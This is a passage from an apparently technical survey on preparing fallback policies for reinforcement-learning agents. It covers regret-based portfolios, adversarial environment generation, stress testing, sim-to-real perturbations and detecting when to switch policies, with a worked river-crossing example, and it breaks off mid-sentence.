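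The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a formula. A clause might be "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true". The proof turns each clause into an environment and each variable into a state, where the agent chooses "true" or "false". The agent goes through the variables in order and gets a reward of 1 as soon as one of its choices satisfies the clause. This is easy in any one environment, but a single policy has to make the same choices in all of them, so it has zero regret everywhere only if its choices satisfy the whole formula.

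Kurtz proves that, for a finite set of environments, it is NP-hard to find the smallest number of policies, $k$, that matches the worst-case cost of a free choice.

With continuous parameters, even checking a finished portfolio is difficult. Engelen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given portfolio's regret is below a limit is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities holds for all real values of its variables. This holds even when the uncertainty is rectangular, which makes the ordinary robust problem tractable. They also prove that, for general uncertainty sets, choosing a portfolio of at most $k$ policies is equivalent to deciding whether some of the variables can be given real values that satisfy the inequalities whatever values the other variables take. They leave the exact difficulty of this selection problem open for rectangular sets.

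One might hope to check only the most extreme environments, which was enough at the river. A small example by Engelen and colleagues shows why this can fail. An action leads to a dead end with probability $x$ and otherwise to a state worth 2. One policy returns from the dead end and tries again, while the other gives up there. With $\gamma=1/2$, the first policy's advantage is

$$\frac{x(1-x)}{4-x}$$

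This is 0 at both $x=0$ and $x=1$, but about 0.072 at $x\approx0.54$. A designer who tests only the extremes would conclude that the two policies are equally good. *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (Song and Marrero, 2026) gives another example, with three states, where a policy loses up to 1.43 at the corners of the uncertainty set but about 1.63 inside it.

### Setting a standard instead of a number

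A designer may care less about regret than about reaching a minimum standard. *Policies Grow on Trees* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2024) looks for policies that reach a goal with at least a given probability, and lets the number of policies vary. In the paper's example, a robot has to bring coffee to a desk with 99% reliability, in rooms where a chair can stand in different places. The robot takes one route if the chair is in the upper left and another if it is on the right. If the chair is near the entrance, no policy is reliable enough.

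The algorithm first looks for one policy that works in the whole family of environments. To make this search manageable, it lets an opponent choose at every step which environment determines the outcome. A policy that meets the standard even then works in every environment. If there is none, the algorithm lets the agent choose the environment at every step instead. If the standard is still out of reach, no policy is good enough in any of the environments. If neither test is conclusive, the algorithm splits the family in two and repeats the process on each part. The result is a tree that assigns each environment either a policy or a note that none is good enough.

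On one benchmark, 246 policies covered 94 million environments, and the computation took less than 30 minutes. Solving the environments one by one covered only 3.7% of them in 24 hours. But the tree can contain many more policies than necessary. In another benchmark, a robot has to deliver coffee to four desks whose positions vary. One policy that visits every cell of the room would always succeed, yet the algorithm produced 2,238 policies. The opponent in the algorithm's test can move a desk away from the robot during the delivery, which can't happen in any environment in the family.

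A fallback can also meet a minimum standard and still have a large regret. If the van only needs a value of 7, the hill road alone is enough, even though its regret is 3.

### Leaving out the outliers

The min–max–min formula protects against the worst environment, so one of the policies can end up serving only a single unusual environment. In *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks*, Ge, Lanier and colleagues (2025) instead try to cover as many tasks as possible. A task counts as covered if the best policy in the set comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

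They give the example of five tasks with target speeds of 10, 12, 20, 22 and 100, where a policy succeeds if it is within 1 of the target. With two policies, minimising the largest error gives speeds of 16 and 100. The largest error is then 6, but only the task at 100 succeeds. Speeds of 11 and 21 succeed in the first four tasks and fail badly in the last. For a fallback, speeds of 11 and 21 make sense if the outlier is rare and failure is tolerable, but are a poor choice if the outlier is the emergency that the fallback is for.

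Ge and colleagues first group tasks with similar parameters, then train one policy for each group. They trained sets of three policies on 30 robotic manipulation tasks and tested them on 20 new ones. After adapting briefly, the policies succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 44% for the best other method.

They also found that performance could get worse as they added policies. This can't happen in the exact problem, because the agent can ignore a policy it doesn't need. But learned policies need training data. Once there are enough policies to cover the training tasks, adding more leaves fewer tasks to train each one, so the policies generalise less well.

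### A choice of actions in every state

Song and Marrero prepare a set of acceptable actions for each state instead of a few complete policies. Two acceptable actions in each of ten states allow $2^{10}=1{,}024$ policies. The user can choose any acceptable action each time a state comes up, and the total loss must stay within a fixed limit in every possible environment, whichever actions the user chooses.

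This replaces the inner minimum in the portfolio formula with a maximum, so the guarantee must hold even for the worst choice. At the river, the right lane and the hill road have a regret of 0.2 as a portfolio. As a set of acceptable actions, they have a worst-case loss of 7, because someone could choose the right lane in a full flood. With a loss limit of 3, only the hill road would be acceptable.

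Sets of actions are more useful when several actions are nearly equally good in every environment. Song and Marrero studied treatments for high blood pressure under uncertain forecasts of patients' blood pressure and cholesterol. About 32.0 million adults had more than one admissible treatment. For 93.6% of them, the method could offer alternatives while guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about 11 days in full health. When they ignored the uncertainty in the forecasts, the method met that limit for only 0.2%.

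## Which modifications should be imagined?

A designer can prepare only a few fallbacks, so the changes most worth imagining are fairly likely ones that would cost the main policy a lot. Suppose the agent always recognises the change $\mu'$ and then uses the best policy for it. Preparing that policy raises the agent's average value by

$$w(\mu')=p(\mu')\cdot\mathrm{reg}(\mu',\pi^*_\mu)$$

Lecerf's "most expected" modification depends only on probability, while a worst-case adversary ignores probability and picks the most harmful change. Multiplying each change's probability by its harm requires estimates of both, but it lets us compare all candidate changes on the same scale.

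### Probability times regret at the river

The table applies this criterion to the river crossing, with invented probabilities. On all other days, conditions are normal.

| Change | Probability | Left lane | Best route | Regret | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight lane closure, $g=0.03$ | 30% | 9.7 | Right lane, 9.8 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Full lane closure, $g=1$ | 10% | 0 | Right lane, 9.8 | 9.8 | 0.98 |
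| Flood, $f=0.5$ | 5% | 5 | Hill road, 7 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Full flood, $f=1$ | 1% | 0 | Hill road, 7 | 7 | 0.07 |
| Storm that closes every route | 2% | 0 | None, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Preparing for the full lane closure is worth almost ten times as much as preparing for the flood of 0.5. But the distance constraint excludes the right lane, because it treats the two lanes as one strategy.

How much does that cost? A fallback can help in several environments, so its total worth is

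$$W(\pi)=\sum_{\mu'}p(\mu')\,\max\left\{0,\;V^{\pi}_{\mu'}-V^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\mu'}\right\}$$

The right lane is worth 1.01 and the hill road 0.87. The difference is small because the hill road also avoids a closed lane, though less well. Together the two fallbacks are worth 1.18, so a designer who already has the right lane gains only 0.17 by adding the hill road.

Lecerf needed the distance constraint to exclude changes too small to matter. Regret already does this, since the slight closure is the most common change in the table but is worth only 0.03. Regret also avoids the tie at the switching point. Suppose the probability of a flood falls linearly to zero as $f$ rises to 1. Probability alone would again select a severity just above 0.3, but the product of probability and regret is proportional to $(1-f)(10f-3)$, which is largest at $f=0.65$.

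A distance constraint is therefore a poor filter when the designer has usable probabilities and values. It makes more sense as a safeguard against changes the designer did not list, because two very similar policies are likely to fail under the same changes.

The criterion gives an upper limit. An agent that misses the change, or notices it too late, recovers less than the full regret.

### Expert lists and logged incidents

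People who know the task can usually list some candidate changes for the designer to rank. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) proposes testing robots that handle objects by varying the objects' positions, the number of objects, surface textures, lighting and the camera's pose. Even a small shift of the camera between training and deployment can greatly reduce performance.

Testing the main policy against such a list can correct wrong guesses about which changes matter. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applied 22 kinds of change to 21 language models that use software tools. On average, accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points under changes to the reward and by about 30 under changes to the transitions. Changes to the available actions lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points for most models, and changes to the observations lowered it by less than 5 for every model. A designer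 who had prepared mainly for faulty observations would have focused on the changes that lowered accuracy least. But a fall in accuracy does not measure regret, which the designer could measure only by training a policy for each change.

Logs also help estimate how likely each modification is. If the left lane closed on 36 of the last 360 days, 10% is a reasonable estimate of the daily chance of a closure. However, a log contains only what happened under the policy in use. The van has always taken the bridge, so its log has no entries for rockfalls on the hill road, and the fallback route will look safer than it is.

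### Confidence sets from data

With enough records, a designer can estimate every transition probability and put a confidence interval around it. The uncertainty set then contains all the MDPs whose probabilities lie within these intervals.

*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) presents an MDP with 716 states and 25 possible treatments, built from the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients as a test problem for learning algorithms. Suppose doctors gave a treatment 20 times in some state and patients improved in 4 of those cases. The estimated probability of improvement is 0.2, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.44. With 400 improvements in 2,000 cases, the interval would run from about 0.18 to 0.22.

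Data are scarcest for unusual actions, which may be the ones a fallback needs. Choudhary and colleagues require 20 occurrences before a treatment counts as available in a state. For rarer treatments, their model substitutes the average effect of the available ones. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it prevents a fallback from gaining anything from a rarely used treatment.

Confidence sets also represent the wrong kind of uncertainty for this purpose. They represent uncertainty about the environment that produced the data, so they shrink towards a single MDP as data accumulates. Ten years of precise traffic data would leave almost no uncertainty about the bridge in normal conditions, but the council could still close a lane tomorrow.

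### Random variation of a simulator

Domain randomisation draws new simulator parameters for every training episode. The ranges it draws from are hard to choose by hand, because a range that is too narrow may exclude the real environment and one that is too wide may make the policy mediocre everywhere.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice of modifications. Their method starts with a single simulated environment and widens the ranges of its parameters as the policy improves, so training becomes steadily harder. With policies trained only in simulation, a real robot hand solved a Rubik's cube. Policies with memory also showed signs of learning about their environment during testing.

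Domain randomisation normally produces one policy for all conditions. A designer can also use the random environments to find where fallbacks are needed, by running the main policy in each one and training a second policy wherever the first does badly. The frequency of a condition in these environments shouldn't be treated as its real probability. If flood severity is sampled uniformly between 0 and 1, about half of the simulated floods will be above 0.5, however often the real river floods that severely.

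### Searches for likely failures

Random draws are inefficient when failures are rare. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) replaces them with a search for the most likely path to a failure. A second learning agent controls the simulator's random events, such as sensor errors and the movements of other vehicles. Among all sequences of disturbances $x_1,\dots,x_T$ that end in a failure, it looks for the one that maximises

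$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t)$$

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. One disturbance with a probability of 0.01 scores −4.6, while three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each together score −6.9, so the search ranks a failure that needs the one rarer disturbance above a failure that needs all three.

The paper reports tests of a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision, and the results contributed to the case for certifying the system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars. Deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by Monte Carlo tree search, a standard search method, and it used less computation.

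A likely failure isn't always worth preparing a fallback for, because some collisions are unavoidable. The 2018 paper also describes a differential version that tests a system relative to a baseline, the older collision-avoidance system TCAS. If the baseline avoids a failure, that failure must be avoidable, so the comparison approximates regret, with an existing system in place of the best policy.

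The search also returns an unlucky sequence of events within the original model, which the designer still has to turn into a change to the environment before training a fallback. For example, if most of the likely crashes at the junction begin with an oncoming driver speeding up, the designer has to express this pattern as a parameter, which could be the share of aggressive drivers.

### Searching for regret directly

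Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a program to generate environments with high regret. The designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and the program chooses their values. Their method, PAIRED, has three learners. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train, the antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same tasks, and the adversary builds the environments. Each round works as follows:

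1. The adversary chooses the parameters $\mu'$.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in that environment.
3. The program estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this estimate, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

Computing the regret exactly would require the best policy for every environment, so the antagonist serves as an approximation of that policy. If the adversary walls off the goal, both agents fail and the adversary earns no reward. It earns a reward only by building an environment that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't.

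The adversary also has a reason to start with easy tasks. If a quick solution earns more reward than a slow one, the antagonist scores highest in the simplest maze that the protagonist still fails to solve. As the protagonist learns to solve simple mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones.

#### What the theory guarantees

Dennis and colleagues prove that if the three learners reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist jointly do as well as they can, the protagonist minimises its largest regret. They also show when minimising the largest regret is enough to ensure success. Suppose a success always pays between 8 and 10 and a failure between 0 and 2, and that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is at most 2 in any environment, while a policy that fails where it could have succeeded has a regret of at least 6 there and so can't minimise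 the largest regret.

The worst-case rule gives no such assurance, because one impossible maze can make every policy tie.

#### What happened in the mazes

Dennis and colleagues trained agents with three kinds of environment generator and tested them in mazes that a person had designed. These are the success rates in the two hardest tests:

| Training environments | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
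| High regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |
| Worst case | 10% | 0% |
| Random | 0% | 0% |

Randomly placed blocks rarely form corridors, and the worst-case adversary learned to build mazes with no way through. In a second experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the worst-case adversary reached full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED kept the task feasible, and its robots performed better when mass and friction changed.

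#### The antagonist as a fallback

Dennis and colleagues keep the protagonist after training, but a designer of fallbacks could instead keep the antagonist as the fallback. The main policy would play the protagonist without learning further. The adversary would search for environments where another policy does much better than the main policy, and the antagonist would learn that policy. Multiplying the adversary's reward by $p(\mu')$ would make it search for the environment where the product of probability and regret is largest. Nobody appears to have tested this variant.

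Regret would have to be estimated carefully. Suppose both agents play four episodes, and a coin toss decides whether each episode's return is 1 or 0. The antagonist's best return is 1 unless it loses all four tosses, so its expected best return is about 0.94. The protagonist's expected average return is 0.5. The estimated regret is therefore about 0.44 on average, although the two policies are equally good. Comparing both agents' average returns, over more episodes, would remove this error.

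#### Regret that no policy can remove

High regret may reflect missing information instead of a bad policy. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, one with the goal on the left and the other with the goal on the right. The correct turn gives a reward of 1 and the wrong turn gives −1. The agent can do no better than guess, so its average reward is 0 and its regret is 1 in both mazes. In ordinary mazes the regret is at most 0.9. An adversary that maximizes regret therefore keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and the agent never becomes good at the others.

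The correction, ReMiDi, trains in stages. After the first stage, it sets aside the environments that the adversary chose and starts a new search among the rest. The policy stays fixed for any history of observations that could have come from the environments already set aside, and can improve for all others.

In one test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, and the adversary could reveal or hide which one was correct. The reward at stake was ten times larger when the correct lever was hidden, so random guessing had a regret of about 19.7, compared with at most 2 when it was visible. Ordinary regret training trained the agent almost entirely on hidden cases, and the agent failed even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi solved every visible case and did as well as ordinary regret training in the hidden ones. On a simulated four-legged robot, ReMiDi had an average return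 of 257, compared with −50 for ordinary regret training.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain irreducible regret, which they note has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Irreducible regret matters for fallbacks because an agent can use a fallback only if it notices the change. If the van's driver cannot learn that the left lane has closed, preparing the right lane as a fallback does not reduce the regret of 9.8.

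#### Estimates that do not measure regret

Many later methods estimate regret without an antagonist, using the agent's own returns and predictions. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two popular estimates in a robot-navigation simulator. One measures how much better an episode went than the agent predicted, and the other compares the best return so far with the agent's prediction. Both tracked the agent's success rate more than its regret, so training often returned to environments the agent had already mastered.

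Rutherford and colleagues instead rank environments by learnability, $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the agent's current success rate in that environment. Learnability is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. By default, their method tests the agent in 5,000 random environments and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores for training.

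The researchers tested each trained agent by running it ten times in each of 10,000 random, solvable environments, then running it again in those where it did worst to get a fresh score. Their method was the most robust of the practical methods in the single-robot navigation task and in two sets of mazes. In the navigation task, an idealised version of regret training did equally well, but only because the researchers restricted it to solvable environments. Without that restriction, it also selected impossible ones and did poorly.

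*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also selects environments by learnability. This is sensible for training a single policy, but it can miss environments that need a fallback. In a full flood, a van on the bridge always fails, so the learnability is zero even though the regret is 7.

A newer regret estimate, from *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026), has a similar limitation. It is based on points in an episode where the agent had good prospects and then lost them. In mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the route to the goal, it identified difficult cases much better than older estimates did, and training by learnability did poorly. But to exclude impossible mazes, Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any maze that the agent has never solved. A designer who tested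 only the main policy would then discard the changes that most need a fallback. The designer therefore has to use a second policy to judge whether an environment is solvable, as PAIRED does.

### Changes proposed by learned models

The methods so far require a simulator whose parameters somebody has defined. Some recent work uses a learned world model to generate training environments, or a language model to decide what to change.

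#### World models

*Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson et al., 2025) trained agents using only recordings of video games. For each of seven games, the researchers used a million recorded steps from 200 levels to train a model to predict the next image. An agent then learned entirely inside this model, from simulated episodes selected automatically for their learning value. The researchers tested the agent in levels that were not in the recordings.

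The agent scored 17% to 47% higher than the best method that learned directly from the recordings. Selecting episodes raised the score by 16% to 41% compared with choosing them at random in the same world model. These are averages over three training runs.

The new levels had different layouts but the same rules. The imagined episodes started from recorded images, and the program varied only their starting point and length. Güzel and colleagues therefore provide good evidence for training inside a learned model, but they didn't use it to imagine a game with changed rules.

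#### Language models

Yoo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*, used a language model to find weaknesses in robot policies that another language model wrote as programs. The first model reads a program and the records of its runs, then changes the scene to make the program fail. For example, if the program looks for objects only at the start, the model can move an object halfway through the run.

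A proposed change earns the score

$$U=(1-s_0)\cdot\max(0,\;s_{\text{end}}-s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the policy's success rate before the revision and $s_{\text{end}}$ is its success rate two rounds later. A scene where success rises from 0 to 0.8 earns 0.8, and one where it rises from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.2. An impossible scene earns nothing. The score has the same purpose as regret but needs no optimal policy, only evidence that a better one exists. The program keeps a revision only if it improves the new scene without doing worse in any earlier one.

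Yoo and colleagues tested the finished policies on held-out changes to simulated scenes, without revising them further. Success rose by between 13.7% and 19.9% for three existing systems. Sonnet 5.5 with these proposals reached 82.6%, while the stronger Fable 5.2 without them reached 71.1% and cost about three times as much. On a real robot arm, policies revised only in simulation succeeded in 92.5% of trials on four new tasks, while the same system without proposals failed every time. For that test, the language model proposed related tasks instead of disturbances, so the 92.5% measures how well the policies handle new goals, not a changed environment.

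The method revises a single program to handle more and more cases. The designer could save each revised version separately to use as a fallback. The language model chooses from a fixed set of functions for changing a scene, within predefined ranges, so people still decide which kinds of change are possible.

### Changes that nobody thought of

Every method above searches a space of modifications that somebody defined, and the next failure may lie outside it. Imagining effects instead of causes partly solves this problem. A burst water main, a crash and a demonstration can all close the left lane, and taking the right lane is the best response to each. The designer can list what the main policy depends on and imagine losing each item in turn. The fast crossing at the junction depends on strong acceleration, an accurate distance reading and a first oncoming driver who doesn't speed up. Any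 of these can fail for reasons nobody has listed, and the slow crossing may still work when one does.

Dennis and colleagues' experiment with a hopping robot supports this idea, since training against pushes on the robot's joints also helped when its mass and the ground's friction changed. But an effect can be unfamiliar too. To prepare for that, the designer can keep one extra policy that just behaves differently from the main one, which is the best remaining argument for the similarity penalty. This policy may still fail along with the main one, as in the riverside road example.

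### Rare events and poor probabilities

If the bridge has not flooded in 300 days, the estimated probability of a flood is zero, but the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about 1%. Suppose driving onto a flooded bridge carries a penalty of 100, so the regret is 107. Preparing for a flood is then worth between 0 and 1.07 per trip. At the top of that range, the flood would matter more than the full lane closure.

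The designer can use the cost of the fallback to calculate how common floods must be to justify it. If training, testing and maintaining the fallback costs 0.05 per trip, it is worthwhile when the probability of a flood exceeds $0.05/107$, or about one day in 2,100. Judging whether floods are more common than that is easier than estimating their exact frequency.

Stress testing is another way to choose modifications. It calculates the probability of a rare failure from those of more common disturbances, which requires knowing which disturbances tend to occur together. If a sensor fault and a brake fault each occur on 1% of trips and are independent, both occur on one trip in 10,000. If the same heavy rain causes both, they could occur together on one trip in 100.

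### Changes the simulator cannot represent

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing a robot simulator's parameters has the same effect as adding extra torque at the joints. But the simulator's equations limit which torques these changes can produce. For example, many simulators use simple motor models that can't reproduce the more complicated friction in real gears, whatever their parameters.

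They add the torque directly. At the start of each training episode, the program creates a small neural network with random weights. The network reads the robot's state and outputs a limited extra torque for each joint, so the disturbance can depend on the robot's posture and speed in ways that no parameter describes. On a humanoid robot 180 cm tall and weighing 100 kg, policies trained this way were more robust than those trained with domain randomisation, both in simulation and in reality.

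Random torques can represent many mechanical faults, but not a missing road or a false sensor reading, which would need random changes to the map or the observations. Random torques also have no natural probabilities, so a designer who finds a damaging random network knows that the main policy has a weakness, but not how often a similar fault will occur.

*Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a simulated running robot performed worse as its dynamics moved further from those of training. A fallback is likely to perform worse in the same way as its imagined environment moves further from the real changed one, so some physical tests are still needed even with a good simulator.

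### Fallbacks that exploit errors in the model

A learning algorithm is designed to find high returns, and in an imagined environment some of these may exist only because the model is wrong. Choosing the best of several candidates adds to the problem. If ten policies are all truly worth 7, and the model's error for each has a standard deviation of 1, the one that looks best will appear to be worth about 8.5 on average.

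Rutherford and colleagues avoided a similar bias by running the agent again after picking its worst environments. For a fallback, the second test should use a different model, since the first would repeat its errors. If the two models' errors are independent, the chosen policy will again score about 7 on average.

The designer can also train several models and distrust policies whose predicted returns vary widely across them. Güzel and colleagues trained several reward predictors to measure uncertainty, but the agent learned from the average prediction. A more cautious designer could train the fallback on the lowest prediction.

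### Too many combinations

Twenty possible faults, each present or absent, give more than a million combinations. Most of these are too rare to matter. If each fault has a probability of 1% and they are independent, three or more occur together only about 0.1% of the time. There are 210 combinations of one or two faults, few enough for a designer to test. When faults share a cause, such as a storm, the designer should treat the cause as a single change. A rare combination needs a separate check only if its consequences would be extreme.

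Testing the existing policies first saves more work. If the right-lane policy already handles a new change well, the designer doesn't need to train another policy for it.

In large environments, the search for modifications has to be selective. Mead and colleagues generate each part of a maze only when the agent is about to see it, so the program generating the maze does no work on places the agent never visits. The program also gets feedback throughout the episode instead of a single score at the end. In mazes with locked doors, the advantage over methods that select from randomly generated mazes grew as the training mazes increased from 13×13 cells to 21×21. Training took about four times as long, so random generation may still be better for small environments.

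## How does the agent know when to switch, and will the fallback work from there?

The van in the river example chooses its route before it sets out, but a car at a junction is already following the main policy when something goes wrong. Its fallback therefore has to start from wherever the main policy has taken it.

Suppose the car is 60 m from the crossing point and moving at 20 m/s (all the figures are invented). The main policy accelerates at 2 m/s² and reaches the point after 2.65 seconds, just ahead of an oncoming car that usually blocks it from 2.8 to 4 seconds. Today a lorry comes instead and blocks the point from 2.5 to 4 seconds, so the fast crossing would end in a collision. The fallback brakes at 4 m/s² to arrive after the lorry has gone. If it takes over after a delay of $\tau$ seconds, the distance in metres that the car covers in the first 4 seconds is

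$$48+24\tau-3\tau^2$$

This has to stay below 60, so the fallback must take over within about 0.54 seconds. After that, even full braking is too late.

In the earlier example, the slow crossing was worth −3 and a crash −5.9, so an immediate switch saves 2.9 points. If the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 second, the switch comes in time in 54% of cases and the fallback saves about 1.6 points on average. With delays of up to 2 seconds, the average saving falls to about 0.8 points.

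### Training from the states where control changes hands

A fallback can also fail in a hand-off state where a better-trained policy would succeed, because a learning algorithm's value estimates are poor in states it has rarely visited. At the junction, the fallback learns to slow down early, so it rarely trains in states where it is close to the crossing point at high speed. The similarity penalty probably makes this worse, because it discourages the fallback from driving at the main policy's speeds.

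In their follow-up study, Lecerf and colleagues deal with this by changing where the fallback's training episodes start. With probability $\beta$, an episode starts from a state chosen at random from those in the main agent's replay buffer in which the car has not yet passed the crossing point. Otherwise, it starts in the usual way. The buffer stores observations, so the program has to reconstruct a state that fits each one, and this may differ from the original state. An episode that starts partway through is also shorter, so the program credits the fallback with the rewards up to that point.

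In the experiments, $\beta=0.5$ worked best. The fallback was worse at taking over with lower values, while higher values made the starting states vary so much that training had trouble converging.

The buffer only contains states from the training environment, where every oncoming driver was aggressive. After a change, the main policy may get the car into situations that never came up in training, such as a cooperative driver slowing down right in front of it. A designer with an imagined environment $\mu'$ could run the main policy in $\mu'$ and start the fallback's episodes from the states it reaches. Some of these states will be hopeless, as in the lorry example after 0.54 seconds, and the designer should leave them out because the fallback can't learn anything useful from them.

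### Simulating both policies before choosing

Lecerf and colleagues combine the two policies with a planner that runs at every time step:

1. At the start of the episode, treat every combination of aggressive and cooperative drivers as equally likely.
2. Compare each driver's speed with the speeds that the two driver models predict, and drop any model whose prediction is off by more than a fixed tolerance.
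3. Draw combinations from those that remain, and simulate the rest of the crossing under each policy.
4. Let the policy with the fewest simulated collisions choose the next action.

They tested the policies on 200 sampled settings of the drivers' behaviour:

| Controller | Success rate | Average score when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Main policy | 0.496 | −1.200 |
| Fallback, usual starts only | 0.885 | −1.500 |
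| Fallback, half its starts from the main policy's states | 0.954 | −1.466 |
| Planner with the main policy and the fallback trained from usual starts | 0.890 | −1.380 |
| Planner with the main policy and the fallback trained from both kinds of start | 1.000 | −1.238 |

Given a penalty of 0.1 per step, the main policy takes about 12 steps when it succeeds, the best fallback takes almost 15, and the best combination takes just over 12. The combination is therefore nearly as fast as the main policy, and it had no collisions.

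The choice of starting states for training the fallback made a large difference. When the fallback was trained only from the usual starts, the planner did hardly better than that fallback driving alone, and worse than the fallback trained with extra starting states driving alone. Since the extra starting states improved the fallback's own driving, some of their advantage comes from broader practice rather than better hand-offs.

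The average scores leave out collisions, which makes the main policy look better than it is. The penalty for a collision is at least 5 points, so with collisions included, the main policy's average would be −3.1 at best.

#### How far the result goes

The results are averages of four runs with the same random seed, so they don't show how much the outcome varies between training runs. Even 200 independent successes would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 1.5% per crossing, which is far too high for a real car.

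The test was also unusually easy for the planner, because every simulated driver followed one of the two models the planner was given. A real driver might fit neither, and then step 2 would leave nothing to simulate. Lecerf and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction of other drivers is simple and that better detection would make the agent more robust.

Even with the right models, the evidence may come late. A cooperative driver slows down only when the car gets close to the crossing point. Until then both models predict much the same speed, so the planner can't tell which one is right.

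The simulations also assume that the car follows the same policy to the end, which makes the agent more cautious than it needs to be. Suppose the main policy would crash in 10% of the remaining combinations, but the planner would detect the danger in time to switch in all of them. Starting with the main policy would then be safe, but the planner counts it as failing 10% of the time and ranks it below a fallback that never crashes.

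### Late detection and false alarms

Often the agent has no list of possible environments to check. It can only judge how suspicious its readings are over time, so it needs a rule for how much evidence justifies switching to the fallback.

Suppose a reading is suspicious with probability 0.1 under normal conditions and 0.8 after a change, and the agent switches after $k$ suspicious readings in a row. If each reading is suspicious with probability $p$, the average wait for $k$ in a row is

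$$\frac{p^{-k}-1}{1-p}$$

The last column of the table below gives the average number of points lost on a 100-step trip. The change is present from the start on one trip in ten, and on those trips the agent loses 1 point for every step before it switches. It loses 3 points for a false alarm, because it then follows the slower policy for the rest of the trip.

| Suspicious readings in a row | Steps to detect the change | Steps until a false alarm | Average cost per trip |
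|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 10 | 2.82 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 110 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 1,110 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 11,110 | 0.74 |

Here, the agent loses the fewest points on average if it waits for three readings before switching. Without a fallback, it would lose 10 points on average, so delays and false alarms take away only a small part of the fallback's benefit. But if the agent lost 20 points for each late step, it should switch at the first suspicious reading, even though nearly every normal trip would then have a false alarm.

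Statisticians usually set a limit on false alarms and then look for the fastest detector. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (2021) applies this to learning agents by minimising the worst-case expected delay under such a limit. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) points out that the best rule for detecting a change may not earn the most reward. In the table, the best number of readings depends on how bad a late step is, which a limit on false alarms does not account for.

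*Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change* (2022) uses dynamic programming to find the best moment to switch, estimating at each step the future loss from switching too early and the loss from having switched too late. Switching early causes a loss because the agent follows the new policy under the old conditions until the change happens.

If the environment keeps changing, the agent has to detect each change separately. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds up the regret over a series of changes. It assumes the maximum regret of 1 per step during every detection delay and allows for false alarms between changes.

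### Finding the best policy by trial

An agent can also try each of its policies and compare the results. Engelen and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler looking for the best of several slot machines. For each policy, their program computes an upper confidence bound, which is the average return so far plus a margin for uncertainty. It runs the policy with the highest bound for 100 steps, updates the bounds and repeats. A policy's margin shrinks as it runs more often, so the program gradually stops trying bad policies.

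This was tested on the data-centre task, with 90 randomly drawn environments that each stayed fixed during the test. With a portfolio of ten policies, the program had found the best one in about half of the tests after 10,000 runs, but the policy it recommended was by then almost as good as the best one.

The two results are consistent because policies with nearly equal returns are hard to tell apart and confusing them lowers the return only slightly. Halving the difference between two policies' returns roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to tell them apart.

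The trials can take a long time. Ten thousand runs of 100 steps make a million steps, which would take almost two years at one minute per step. The program also has to run bad policies to find out that they are bad. That may be acceptable for a cooling system that wastes some energy, but not for a car that could crash while learning which crossing is safe. The method uses only the total return of each run, even though a single temperature reading might provide much more information about the environment.

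### Learning which conditions suit which policy

Designers can run the dangerous trials in a simulator and have the agent recognise the conditions later. In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a runtime monitor, a program that tracks the system while it operates and chooses which controller to use based on context, such as the weather, the time of day or the type of road.

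In each training round, the program picks a context and a controller, runs the system, and records whether it violated a safety rule, for instance by leaving its lane. From these results, it estimates the probability of a violation for each controller $c$ in context $\xi$:

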